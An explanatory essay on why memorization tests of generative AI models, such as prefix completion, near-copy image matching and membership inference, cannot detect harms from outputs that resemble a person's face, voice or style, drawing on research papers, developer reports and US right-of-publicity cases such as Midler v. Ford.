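# Harms from resemblance that memorization tests of AI models cannot detect

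## What memorization tests measure

Generative AI models produce new text, images, sound or video by following patterns in their training data. A memorization test checks whether a model can also reproduce individual items from that data, exactly or nearly so. Researchers and developers run these tests mainly because a model may leak private information or output copies of copyrighted works. But an output can also harm someone without copying anything. A new song in a living singer's voice, or a new photograph of a politician at an event that never took place, may match no item in the training data. Memorization tests cannot detect such harms because they only compare outputs with individual training items.

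### What a model learns from its training records

A training record is one item in the training data, such as a document, an image or a recording. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until its outputs share statistical properties with the records. A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program then picks one, appends it and repeats the process. After "once upon a", a model trained on fairy tales will probably rank "time" first. To train a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, a program adds random noise to pictures and adjusts the model until it can predict that noise. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and uses the model to remove the noise over many steps, usually guided by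 a text prompt.

The patterns come in all sizes. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, an essay on copyright and AI, give concepts, styles and artistic media as examples: an image model can learn that cats have fur and tails, what photorealism looks like, and what an oil painting looks like. Some patterns are detailed enough to pin down one particular record. Memorization, on this account, differs from the rest of learning only in degree. Cooper and Grimmelmann draw the line with a definition in four parts. A model has memorized something when

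1. someone can reconstruct from the model, by whatever means,
2. an exact or near-exact copy
3. of a substantial portion
4. of a specific piece of training data.

The fourth part matters most for harms of resemblance. It requires a copy to be of a particular record that a tester could find in the data and compare with the output. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of pictures a user made with the image generator DALL·E 3, in which Darth Vader has a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. Anyone who knows the *Star Wars* films recognises him. But no training image shows the scene, so the pictures are not evidence of memorization, even though they may raise other copyright questions. The helmet alone might nearly copy one in a training image, but researchers who test image models compare whole pictures.

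Memorization in this sense is a property of the trained model. Extraction means getting a memorized record out of the model by prompting it. Nobody can read records directly from the parameters, so researchers mostly measure memorization by attempting extraction. If an attempt fails, the model may still hold the record in a form that the prompt did not reach.

Developers have legal reasons to care about the result. *On Memorization*, a May 2026 post from Authors Alliance, a group that represents authors, counts roughly 100 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States and predicts that more of them will raise memorization. In one of the best known, filed against Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, the *New York Times* alleges that OpenAI's models memorized its articles.

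### Prefix completion

The *Times* backed its claim with the most common kind of test. It gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, text from one of its own articles and looked at what came next. One article dealt with the city's taxi trade:

| Part of the test | Text |
|---|---|
| Prefix | A passage from the article, which breaks off before "exempted it from regulations" |
| True continuation | "... one of the best-known symbols of New York — its signature yellow cabs ..." |
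| Model's continuation | "... one of the best-known symbols of New York — its yellow cabs ..." |

The output reproduces several paragraphs of the article with small changes. GPT-4 replaces the *Times*'s "fund priorities" with "fund key initiatives" and omits two sentences, one of them about the city's income from taxi medallions.

Researchers use a stricter version called prefix completion. The tester takes 100 consecutive tokens from a training record, gives the model the first 50 as a prefix, and has it generate 50 more, usually by choosing the most probable token at each step. If all 50 match the record, the passage counts as exactly memorized. Many testers also count a passage as approximately memorized if the edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other) is no more than 10% of its length. Suppose each word in the taxi article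 is one token. The first 27 words of GPT-4's continuation match, but then "signature" is missing and every later word moves up one place, so the passage is not exactly memorized. The edit distance is two, one for the missing word and one for the extra word that fills the gap at the end. That is 4% of 50, so the passage counts as approximately memorized.

A match is weak evidence of memorization if any competent model would have produced the same words. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often that happens. They ran prefix completion on OLMo 2 32B, a language model with a public training corpus, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that corpus and 5,000 from entries dated after the corpus closed. With suffixes of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, against a false-positive floor of 1.84% that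 they derived from the newer ones. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore due to predictable text. With suffixes of 50 tokens, the rate fell to 0.74% and the floor to 0.04%, so nearly all of the longer matches are good evidence of memorization.

A finer version of the test replaces the yes-or-no match with a probability. For a prefix $p$ and a continuation $y$ of $\ell$ tokens, the model's probability of producing exactly that continuation is

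$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_{<t}),$$

the product of the probabilities of each token given everything before it. The tester claims memorization only when this number exceeds what comparable text from outside the training data reaches. For whole books, Cooper and colleagues took the comparison text from a later book by the same author. By that standard Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, though only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. The two books share the author's style, so any wording that the style alone makes likely also raises the threshold. The test discounts style on purpose, and it should, because its target is the text of one book.

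Small changes in a test's set-up can substantially change its result. Chat products wrap a user's text in a template, with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. In the training data the suffix directly follows the prefix, but in a chat the marker separates them, so the model is no longer continuing the same text. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) reports that the template substantially lowered measured memorization for every model and every prefix length tested. A low rate measured through a chat product may therefore reflect the template more than how much the model has memorized.

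### Extraction without the data, and near-copy matching

Prefix completion requires the training records, which outsiders often lack. An outsider can instead generate many outputs and look for signs that some are copies. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They assumed an attacker who knows some captions from the training data but does not have the pictures. Their main target was Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. They generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, 175 million in all. Two runs from different random noise normally give different pictures, so when at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers predicted that the model was reproducing a training image. They then checked these predictions against the training data.

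The check found 94 training images that the model had reproduced to within a fixed distance of the originals. Inspection by eye found "a further 13". The paper gives the total as 109, although 94 and 13 make 107. Both totals are tiny, and the model is now several generations old, but the result mattered because some researchers had proposed using diffusion models to protect the privacy of real images. Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject.

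For pictures, "nearly identical" requires a measure. Nasr and colleagues used a distance between two images $a$ and $b$, each consisting of $n$ colour values scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-b_i)^2}.$$

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" counted a training image as extracted from Stable Diffusion when a generated image came within a distance of 0.15 of it. Plain distance can rate two unrelated pictures as close because both have grey backgrounds. To avoid this when searching for repeated outputs, the researchers cut each image into 16 tiles and used the largest distance between corresponding tiles. In a separate experiment on small pictures, almost every match under a strict threshold was blue sky or green landscape, so they tested whether an output was unusually close to one training image compared with that image's nearest neighbours.

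The same researchers asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama. The picture was entirely recognisable, but they did not count it as memorized because its distance from each of the four nearest training images was above 0.3, twice the threshold. They called their definition intentionally conservative and conceded that new, recognisable pictures of real people could still harm privacy.

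Sound needs its own measure, as Cooper and Grimmelmann note about music. Two recordings of the same performance can differ at every instant if one starts a fraction of a second late, so a sensible test compares features such as melody or the mix of frequencies over time. As with images, the test compares one output with one recording from the training data and counts the output as memorized if the difference between them is within a set limit.

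### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a given record was in a model's training data. It does not require the model to reproduce the record. Training reduces a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, especially on the training records, so an unusually low loss on a photograph suggests that the photograph was among them. The simplest attack classifies a record as training data if its loss is below a threshold. A stronger attack trains additional models on random halves of a dataset to estimate what loss to expect on a given record when it was in the half used for training and when it was not.

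Researchers usually report the share of training records an attack finds while wrongly flagging 1% of other records. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) identified 94.57% of training images at that error rate for a type of image generator that builds a picture token by token, against 6.38% for diffusion models under comparable attacks. With dataset inference, which pools evidence over several records, they needed as few as four images to establish that a collection had been part of the training data. Prefix completion also works on these generators because they can continue a picture from its first tokens, and Kowalczuk and colleagues extracted 698 training images from the worst-affected model.

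A successful membership attack reveals that a particular record, such as a clinic's patient file or a photographer's portfolio, was in the training data. If a developer never used a singer's recordings, the correct answer for those recordings is "no", however much the model's output sounds like her.

### Statistical tests for data copying

All the tests so far score single records or single outputs. Data-copying tests check whether a sample of a model's outputs, taken as a whole, lies closer to the training records than it should. Meehan and colleagues proposed a widely used one in 2020. It compares the distances of generated images and held-out images, which are real images not used in training, to the training set. If the generated images are systematically nearer, the test reports copying.

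*The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) shows that this inference can fail badly. A model that keeps to typical cases will produce images close to the training set because typical images are close to everything. In one demonstration, Majhi and Bagchi drew data from a bell-shaped distribution in ten dimensions and let a "model" sample from a narrower one without access to the training set. The 2020 test gave a score of −9.8, which indicates copying, when a normal score would be near zero.

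Their replacement is a swap test, which they published in October 2026. It pools the training images and an equal number of held-out images, shuffles the labels "training" and "held-out" at random, and recomputes the statistic after each shuffle. If the model copied nothing, the true labels should look like just another shuffle. With $B$ shuffles, a statistic $S$ under the true labels and $S_b$ under shuffle $b$, the test's p-value is

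$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : S_b \ge S\}}{1 + B}.$$

When the held-out images are a random split of the same pool, the chance of a false alarm stays below any level the tester fixes in advance, for any choice of $S$. The narrower bell gets $p = 0.91$, which is no evidence of copying.

What a flag means still depends on the choice of $S$. Majhi and Bagchi assembled 24 image generators that copy essentially nothing. The 2020 test flagged ten of them. The swap test still flagged seven when $S$ was the share of outputs whose nearest real image is a training image. The outputs of those seven depend on the training images and lean towards them, but do not reproduce them. When $S$ counted only near-duplicates, the test flagged none of the 24 and caught all four generators in the study that do copy. This makes it a better test of copying, because it ignores every relation between output and data except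 reproduction.

### The common form of the tests

Most of these methods share one rule. Let $D$ be the dataset, $x$ a record in it, $y$ an output, and $s(y,x)$ an overlap measure, meaning a score of how much wording, sound or image content the output shares with the record. The test flags $y$ when

$$\max_{x \in D} s(y,x) \ge \tau,$$

that is, when its greatest similarity to any record passes a threshold $\tau$. Prefix completion uses matching tokens for $s$ and, to save work, compares the output only with the record that supplied the prefix. Near-copy matching for images uses a distance, so the inequality turns round and the test looks for the smallest distance. A near-duplicate count applies the rule to every output in a sample and compares the total with the total for held-out images. Membership inference is the exception: it drops $y$ and puts a threshold on the model's loss for $x$.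 Even so, its subject is a record.

The rule has terms for an output, a set of records $D$ and a threshold, but none for a person. Someone's voice or face can affect the result only if the output is close, as a whole, to a particular recording or photograph of them in $D$.

Near-copy matching is useful for the copies it can detect because each match comes with evidence. A tester can show a court the model's output beside the matching article, or show a developer which record to remove. Authors Alliance describes an experiment in which language models given further training only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text from more than 30 other authors, in some cases over 80% of a book, with single stretches of more than 460 words. Near-copy matching can also catch a private photograph or medical scan that a scraper collected by accident. Duplication in the training data is a frequent cause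 of such copying. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-copies in its training set, although their search favoured duplicated images.

### What developers report

Several developers now publish memorization results when they release a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) defines the memorization rate as the share of the model's generations that match its training data, using prefixes and suffixes of 50 tokens and the 10% rule for approximate matches. It concludes that Gemma 3 models memorize long texts at a much lower rate than earlier Google models. Approximate matches were on average about 24 times as common as exact ones, so counting only exact matches would have missed most of the memorization found. Google's report on its larger commercial models, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), uses the same method and finds the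 same downward trend.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report the lowest figure in *VaultGemma*, which describes a small Google model trained under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result of training. They tested about a million training samples and detected no memorization, exact or approximate. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, then tested the same model with prefix completion on nearly 15,000 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for a similar Google model trained without differential privacy. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data and ran no comparison with unseen text, so predictability may account for some of the matches. It can hardly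 account for all of them, since one was the second half of a cryptographic hash, which looks random. The two results are compatible because the first study drew records evenly from the training data, where most probably occur once, while the second used repeated passages of the kind an attacker would choose.

Other developers tested for memorization by planting texts in the training data. *Apertus* (2025), a report on open language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, describes inserting texts from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, some of them as often as 128 times. The developers also used a training method that leaves selected tokens out of the training signal, so that the model never learns a long passage without gaps. Overlap between the models' continuations and the planted texts stayed at about 0.18 on ROUGE-L, a measure that runs from 0 to 1, which is the level for unrelated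 Gutenberg texts. The developers conclude that the method works, and the result is strong because they knew exactly what the model had been given and how often.

Reports on smaller language communities reach similar conclusions with looser tests. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which presents a collection of European Portuguese web pages, describes memorization as minimal in a model trained on them. For over 99% of samples, the model's continuation shared six or fewer consecutive words with the original. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports a test in which a multilingual European model continued 965 training documents from their first halves. Most continuations differed in wording from the originals, but a few came close, including that of an Estonian medical text that appeared several times in the training data, along with translations.

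Google also checks for personal information, using a tool that recognises names, addresses and the like. The Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 reports both say Google found none, but the tool examined only outputs that the earlier test had classed as memorized, so it would never have checked an invented letter in a real person's name. *TildeOpen LLM* uses a similarly narrow standard, by which a model free of memorization should write continuations that are "fluent and topically coherent but lexically distinct from the reference". A passage on the author's usual subject and in the author's style would meet that standard as long as the wording was new.

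## What it means for an output to resemble a person or a group

An output $y$ *resembles* a person or group $p$ when a stated audience $A$ recognises $p$ in it. Memorization tests relate an output to a dataset $D$, which is not part of this definition. Stable Diffusion's new photograph of Barack Obama resembled him because viewers could recognise him, regardless of which pictures were in the training data.

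The definition of resemblance should include the audience because people differ in whom they can recognise. A recording may sound like a radio host to regular listeners but like no one in particular to everyone else, so whether it resembles the host depends on which listeners are judging.

An audience may recognise a person in an output as the one shown, the one speaking or the one who made the work. They can do so without being fooled, as when viewers recognise a politician in a parody but know that an actor is playing the part. With a group, the audience recognises a kind of person, perhaps from a dialect or a way of dressing. Members of the group and outsiders may disagree about whether an output resembles the group, and outsiders may accept a caricature that members reject.

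Bukingolts (2025), in *Mimetic AI Systems*, uses a similar scheme for deliberate impersonation. It has a target, an audience, and an operator who uses the system and passes on its outputs. The operator always belongs to the audience and may be its only member, as when someone has a chatbot write like a former partner and shows nobody the result. The target can be a public figure, a private individual, or a "proxy figure" such as the animation company Studio Ghibli, whose look is the joint work of many artists. Bukingolts requires a target that someone can name, while the definition of resemblance used here also covers groups such as the speakers of a dialect. It also needs no operator, because an output can resemble someone without anyone intending it.

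### Imitation, likeness and style

*Imitation* is resemblance that a user or developer intended, or that a model was trained to produce. For example, a user may ask for a song in a named singer's voice, or a developer may train a model on one writer's letters so that it answers as she would. Intent matters a great deal for blame but less for the harm, since a listener who mistakes one voice for another is equally mistaken whether or not anyone planned the resemblance.

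In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) use "imitation" slightly differently, applying it whenever a person or an art style is recognisable in the pictures a model generates from varied prompts. Because their prompts name the person or artist, they measure imitation in both senses.

*Likeness* means the features by which others recognise a person, above all face, voice and name. *Style* means the recurring features by which people recognise a maker's works, apart from the content of any one work. A realistic new portrait of Van Gogh uses his likeness, while a picture of a petrol station in his swirling brushstrokes uses his style. The portrait resembles him if viewers recognise him as its subject, and the petrol station picture does if they recognise him as its apparent painter.

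American law treats style and likeness differently. *When Style Becomes Substance* (Yi, 2026) explains that courts class style as an idea, and copyright protects only particular expressions of ideas. Likeness falls under the right of publicity, a state-law right to control commercial use of one's identity. Yi argues that this right could extend to style, because the public may know an artist by a style as readily as by a face. One precedent is *White v. Samsung*, in which a federal appeals court sided with the game-show presenter Vanna White over an advertisement. The advertisement used a robot dressed like her and posed as if turning the letters on *Wheel of Fortune*, but not her name or face. The case supports a broad view of likeness, but it concerned White's public persona, and extending it to artistic style is Yi's proposal.

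### What resemblance is not

Copying a book's plot or characters makes one work resemble another. American courts test for such copying by asking whether the works are substantially similar, and *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that near-verbatim outputs can infringe copyright as well as exact ones. Even a few words may be enough. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite a ruling that the words "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug infringed the film's copyright, although nobody would recognise a real person in the mug. A new story with its own plot and characters can still strike readers as the work of a particular novelist.

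A false statement about someone can harm them without resembling them. If a chatbot wrongly reports that a dentist was convicted of fraud, readers know from the name whom the claim is about, but they don't take the sentence for the dentist's own words. A name contributes to resemblance when it serves as a signature, a byline or the heading of a profile. Inferring private attributes can also harm people without any resemblance. A model that infers from a woman's posts that she is pregnant may expose her secret in prose that sounds nothing like her.

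Unauthorised use of training data happens before a model produces any output, so it is a separate issue from whether an output resembles someone. A developer could train on a million portraits without permission and release a model that draws only landscapes, or license every recording it uses and still produce a voice that listeners mistake for that of someone whose recordings it never used. In *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026), the federal court for the Northern District of California drew this distinction when it found that a radio host's complaint about an AI podcast voice concerned the tool's output, not the copying of his recordings.

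### Four routes to resemblance

A model can learn what someone looks like from hundreds of photographs and then draw that person in a new scene. To estimate how many photographs this takes, Verma and colleagues chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians and estimated how many images of each person were in the training data of several versions of Stable Diffusion. They generated 1,000 pictures of each person from five prompts, such as "Close-up headshot of X", and used a face-recognition model to compare the generated faces with the training photographs.

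Similarity scores were near zero for people with few training images and jumped once the number of images reached a threshold. In two early versions of the model, the threshold was 364 images for celebrities and 234 for politicians. In a later version, it was 527 and 369. Art styles needed fewer images, as few as 112 for classical artists. The type of image also mattered. The training data had 706 images of the television personality Cacee Cobb, but only six showed her alone, and the model imitated her poorly.

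These thresholds are rough. Verma and colleagues compared different people within one model, because training a new model for each number of images would have cost far too much. They also counted images by the names in captions, which can miss images of people who go by more than one name. The actress Thandiwe Newton seemed to be an exception, with 172 images and a high score, until the researchers found another 12,177 under the spelling "Thandie". Human judgement still supports the general pattern. Fifteen people rated how closely generated pictures of 40 celebrities resembled real photographs, and the ratings agreed with the estimated threshold in 82.5% of cases.

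A user can also give a model a reference sample, such as a recording, photograph or piece of writing, when asking for an output. In a typical voice-cloning system, one part of the model turns the recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice, and another part generates new speech to fit that description. The model's parameters stay the same, and the recording need not have been in the training data. The model has learned from other speakers how voices vary, so it can represent a voice it has never encountered. Bukingolts notes that by 2020 fifteen seconds of audio were enough to clone a voice.

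A user can make an output resemble a person by describing them in words. A prompt might ask for a tall lifeguard in his sixties with a broken nose and a white moustache. People who use the beach where such a man works may recognise him in the output, even though the user supplied neither his name nor his picture. For text, the description could list someone's favourite phrases, spelling mistakes and opinions. A name alone helps only if the model has already learned to connect it with a face, a voice or a way of writing.

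Among many invented faces, voices and names, some will resemble a real person's by chance. This happened in fiction long before AI. A Manhattan psychiatrist called Dr. Allen once sued over a book whose fictional Dr. Allen also practised psychiatry in Manhattan. New York's highest court later described the case as one of mere coincidence in *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts, Inc* (1984). A developer can also hire an actor who sounds like a celebrity and build a synthetic voice from the actor's recordings. The synthetic voice may closely match a recording in the training data, but that recording will be of the actor, and the data may contain nothing of the celebrity.

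### Matching a record and resembling a person

Because several of these routes involve no copying, an output can resemble a person without matching a record. It can also match a record without resembling anyone:

| | Resembles a person | Resembles no person |
|---|---|---|
| **Matches a training record** | Stable Diffusion's near-copy of a photograph of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz | An alphabetical list of the fifty US states, repeated from a web page |
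| **Matches no training record** | Stable Diffusion's new photograph of Barack Obama | DALL·E 3's pictures of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident |

The Lotz picture is a standard example of extraction. Cooper and Grimmelmann recount that researchers prompted the model with her name alone and got back a particular training photograph, slightly shifted and grainier. The Vader pictures are a borderline case because viewers recognise a character, and the mask hides any actor underneath. Bukingolts's scheme allows the character to be treated as a proxy for the people who designed him, which would move the pictures one column to the left. A memorization test can distinguish the rows of this table but not the columns.

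### Whose recognition counts

Well before generative AI, advertisers hired people who looked or sounded like celebrities, and courts had to decide who must recognise the celebrity in the imitation. Legal liability usually requires a commercial purpose as well as resemblance, but the cases are still useful because they record in detail which people mistook the imitator for the celebrity.

In the mid-1980s the advertising agency Young & Rubicam made a series of television commercials for Ford, each with a popular song from the 1970s. The agency wanted the original singers, but Bette Midler's manager declined, so it hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years. The agency played her Midler's recording of "Do You Want To Dance" and told her to "sound as much as possible like the Bette Midler record". The agency had licensed the song, and the commercial used neither Midler's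 name nor her picture.

Midler sued, and a trial judge dismissed her case. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived it in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988). The judges limited their ruling to advertisers who deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell something. A jury then ordered the agency to pay Midler $400,000, and the Supreme Court let the award stand (*Supreme Court Upholds Midler Copycat Ruling*, Los Angeles Times, 1992).

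Only listeners who knew Midler's singing could judge whether the commercial resembled it. Several told her that it sounded exactly like her record. Friends of Hedwig's also thought they were hearing Midler, which is especially good evidence because they presumably knew Hedwig's voice too. A viewer who had never heard of Midler would have missed the resemblance, but that is no evidence against it.

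A test that compared melodies would have matched Hedwig's recording with Midler's, but it would also have matched a faithful cover by someone who sounded nothing like Midler. The *Los Angeles Times* counted at least eight other singers who had recorded the song. A match would show only that two recordings were of the same song, which the agency had paid for. Nancy Sinatra had lost an earlier case over another Young & Rubicam campaign because she claimed rights in a song and its arrangement. Midler claimed only her voice, which the Ninth Circuit called "more personal than any work of authorship".

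Hedwig imitated Midler on instructions. The origin of Sky, one of the voices OpenAI gave ChatGPT in 2023, is less clear. Some internet users linked it to the actress Scarlett Johansson, who objected in May 2024 and hired lawyers. OpenAI withdrew the voice but denied any imitation. It wrote in *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* that Sky's voice belonged to another professional actress "using her own natural speaking voice". According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had cast this actress before approaching Johansson. The Spokesman-Review's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, a reprinted *Washington Post* investigation, reports that the actress's voice in an early test recording sounded identical to Sky. The actress's agent said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson to her.

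This is good evidence that the actress was not doing an impression. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's motives, because someone can choose an actress for a resemblance without telling her. Sky resembled Johansson to listeners who heard Johansson in it, whatever the actress or OpenAI intended. People who know the actress would hear the actress, so one output can resemble two people, each to a different audience. The actress has as much right to her natural voice as Johansson has to hers.

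Look-alikes raise the same difficulty with faces. In 1983 the makers of a Christian Dior advertisement staged a wedding and hired Barbara Reynolds, a congressman's appointments secretary who looked remarkably like Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis, to stand among the guests. Onassis sued. Reynolds argued that nobody could stop her from using her own face. In *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984), a trial judge in the New York Supreme Court ruled that she could be stopped, at least from appearing in advertisements contrived to make her pass for someone else. The judge noted that three real celebrities near Reynolds made the picture more convincing. Viewers use the whole output to recognise a person, so the same face may resemble someone in one setting and not in another.

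A second case turned on how strong the recognition had to be. The Southern District of New York's *Allen v. National Video, Inc* (1985) concerned an advertisement for a video-rental chain. It showed a look-alike of the director Woody Allen leaning on a shop counter beside tapes of Allen's films. Constance Baker Motley, the judge, applied two standards to it:

- New York's privacy statute covered the picture only if most people who could identify a real photograph of Allen would think this was one. It was not enough that the picture reminded them of him. Motley declined to settle the point, partly because film fans might spot the double.
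- Federal law on misleading advertising required only that an appreciable number of ordinary consumers were likely to think Allen had endorsed the chain. On this ground Allen won.

The two standards applied to the same advertisement but differed in how many people had to respond to it and what those people had to believe. Anyone who says that an output resembles a person therefore has to specify this number and this belief, and any method of scoring recognition has to include them.

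An output resembles an individual only if it singles that person out from others of the same type. In 2018 New York's highest court rejected the actress Lindsay Lohan's claim that a character in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* used her likeness. *Lindsay Lohan Loses Publicity Rights Case Over Grand Theft Auto*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's view that the character was a generic young woman without "any particular identifying physical characteristics". Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Lohan Loses Yet Another Right of Publicity Claim* says the character looks as much like the model Kate Upton as like Lohan. The character may still resemble a group, because the court recognised in it the "style, look, and persona of a modern, beach-going young woman".

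Sometimes only a few people can recognise the person an output resembles. In 1977 a photographer took a picture of Susan Cohen and her four-year-old daughter bathing naked in a stream on private land, seen from behind with their faces hidden. A company used it in magazines to advertise a cellulite treatment, and Cohen's husband recognised them in one. The New York Court of Appeals let the case go to a jury, reasoning that someone who knew the pair could identify them by their hair, build and posture. The photograph really did show the Cohens, so the ruling does not settle how alike two different people must look, but it does establish that recognition by people close to the subject can be enough. Likewise, a generated picture of a schoolgirl may be unmistakable to her classmates even if strangers would not recognise her.

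The judges left open whether it would be enough for Cohen to recognise herself. In a concurring opinion at an earlier stage of *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts, Inc.*, Justice Silverman had argued that it would, because the privacy statute protects a person's own feelings. He reasoned that defamation differs because it injures a person's reputation, so other people must be able to tell whom the statement is about. The type of harm can also help determine who must recognise the person in an AI output. For a false endorsement, it is the advertiser's customers. For a cloned voice asking for money over the phone, it may be a single relative.

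## The argument that memorization tests cannot be enough

The argument has three premises:

1. A memorization test flags an output only for its similarity to a training record.
2. Some harms depend only on an audience recognising a person or group in an output.
3. An audience can recognise a person or group in an output that is not similar to any training record.

Therefore, a model can pass every memorization test and still cause these harms.

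The first premise follows from how the tests work: they compare outputs with records. Membership inference ignores outputs altogether, so it cannot flag one.

The second premise means that some harms do not depend on the training data once the output, its audience and its use are fixed. Suppose a father gets a phone call in his daughter's voice asking for money. The recording might come from a model trained on her voice messages or from one trained only on strangers' voices. If the two recordings are identical, he is equally likely to pay. The premise does not cover harms that depend on the data. For example, a singer whose recordings a developer used without payment has a complaint whatever the model produces.

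Stable Diffusion's new photograph of Barack Obama is enough to establish the third premise. A hypothetical voice-cloning system extends the argument from one output to a whole model. The system has memorized nothing, and its training data never included the daughter. It reproduces no training recordings, and a membership test on her messages is correctly negative. A caller with a few seconds of her speech as a reference sample can still use the system to deceive her father. This shows only that such deception is possible, and experiments are needed to measure how often it happens.

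A test's result can also change while the harm stays the same. Testers who look for near-copies often have only part of the training data when the dataset consists of web links. Verma and colleagues could download only 74% of the pictures they looked for in Stable Diffusion's training data, because the other links had died. If the original of a copied portrait is among the missing pictures, the test will miss the copy, even though viewers can recognise the sitter just as easily.

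### Redefining memorization

Someone could reject the first premise by defining memorization more broadly. In an everyday sense, a model that can draw like a living illustrator has memorized her style, so perhaps a memorization test should cover style too.

But a tester who drops Cooper and Grimmelmann's requirement of a specific piece of training data has nothing to compare the output with. The tester then has to find out whether people recognise the illustrator in the output, which is a test of resemblance. Even if this is called a memorization test, the existing memorization tests are no better at measuring resemblance.

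A still broader definition counts any information a model holds about its training data. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs in learning theory that a model must hold some such information to learn at all, even on simple problems. Some of these proofs show that the information exists without identifying it. Every useful model has memorized something under this definition, so it cannot distinguish a model that imitates the illustrator from one that does not. Neither of the wider definitions covers a user who uploads the illustrator's drawings as reference samples, because the model then gets her style from the user.

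### Loosening the threshold

A tester could keep the definition and accept weaker matches. To catch the new picture of Obama, the tester would have to raise the distance limit used for Stable Diffusion from 0.15 to above 0.3.

At that level, the distance depends little on who is in the picture. A blank mid-grey rectangle is within 0.3 of any photograph whose colour values all lie between 0.2 and 0.8, as they might in a picture taken in fog, and within 0.5 of every possible picture. Two images of random coloured static, with each value drawn evenly between 0 and 1, are typically about 0.41 apart, because the average squared difference is 1/6. A threshold loose enough to match a new portrait would therefore also match many pictures with nothing in common.

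Text has the same problem. Cooper and colleagues found that predictable wording accounts for a much larger share of 10-token matches than of 50-token matches. A forged letter in someone's style might not share even 10 consecutive tokens with that person's real letters. Shortening the required match therefore produces more false alarms and may still miss the forgery.

Replacing the overlap measure is more promising. Verma and colleagues found general-purpose image comparison unreliable for telling two people's faces apart, so they used a face-recognition model. A similarity score from such a model would probably have caught the Obama picture.

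But it would have done so by recognising Obama. The result would be much the same if the training set held a completely different collection of photographs of him. The tester would be using the training set as a gallery of known faces, and it is a poor gallery. It lacks anyone whose picture the developer never collected, and its size causes false alarms. Suppose a face-recognition system has a false match rate of one in a million, meaning that it wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people. If the training set shows a million people, and errors are independent, the chance that an entirely invented face matches at least one of them is

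$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

Comparing the output with one named person avoids this problem, but then the tester needs photographs of that person and no longer needs the training set.

### Removing a person's data

Another response is to delete a person's records before training. A model that never learns what she looks like should be unable to draw her, so the gap between memorization and resemblance would not matter in practice.

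This is partly right for resemblance that a model learns from data about the person. The thresholds that Verma and colleagues estimated for faces, between 234 and 527 images, suggest that removing most of someone's pictures would stop an image generator from drawing her on request. But those pictures are hard to find. On average, only 60% of the images whose captions named a person or style contained that person or style, so deleting by name removes many pictures unnecessarily. It also misses pictures whose captions give no name or a different one. The painter Gustav Adolf Mossa seemed to have 19 images in the data, but another 15,850 had captions that called him just "Mossa".

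Deletion does much less to prevent resemblance that arises in other ways. A user can supply a sample of a face or voice after training, and researchers who retrained a voice-cloning model without certain speakers found that it could still imitate them. A user can also describe a person in words. A developer who deleted every recording by Bette Midler could still train on the backup singer who imitated her. Deletion also cannot prevent a chance resemblance to someone who was never in the data.

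### Whether anyone relies on these tests for imitation

The argument might be sound but pointless, because it is hard to find a developer who says that memorization tests cover imitation.

The more realistic worry is that memorization takes up most of the attention that researchers give to people in the training data. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and 92% dealt with either memorization of training data or cryptographic protection of users' chats. Given this focus, a developer looking for a ready-made privacy test is likely to find one for memorization. The share for memorization alone is lower than 92%, however, because the figure combines two topics, and the researchers may not think that their work covers imitation.

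Mireshghallah and Li want a broader view, and they list five kinds of privacy incident:

- a model repeats its training data
- a provider leaks or misuses users' chats
- an AI agent passes on private documents
- a model infers someone's age, location or other attributes
- a model gathers scattered public facts about someone

In all five items on the list, somebody learns something about the victim. A fake recording of her voice may reveal nothing about her, so it doesn't fit any of them. Even a critique of the focus on memorization can therefore leave out imitation.

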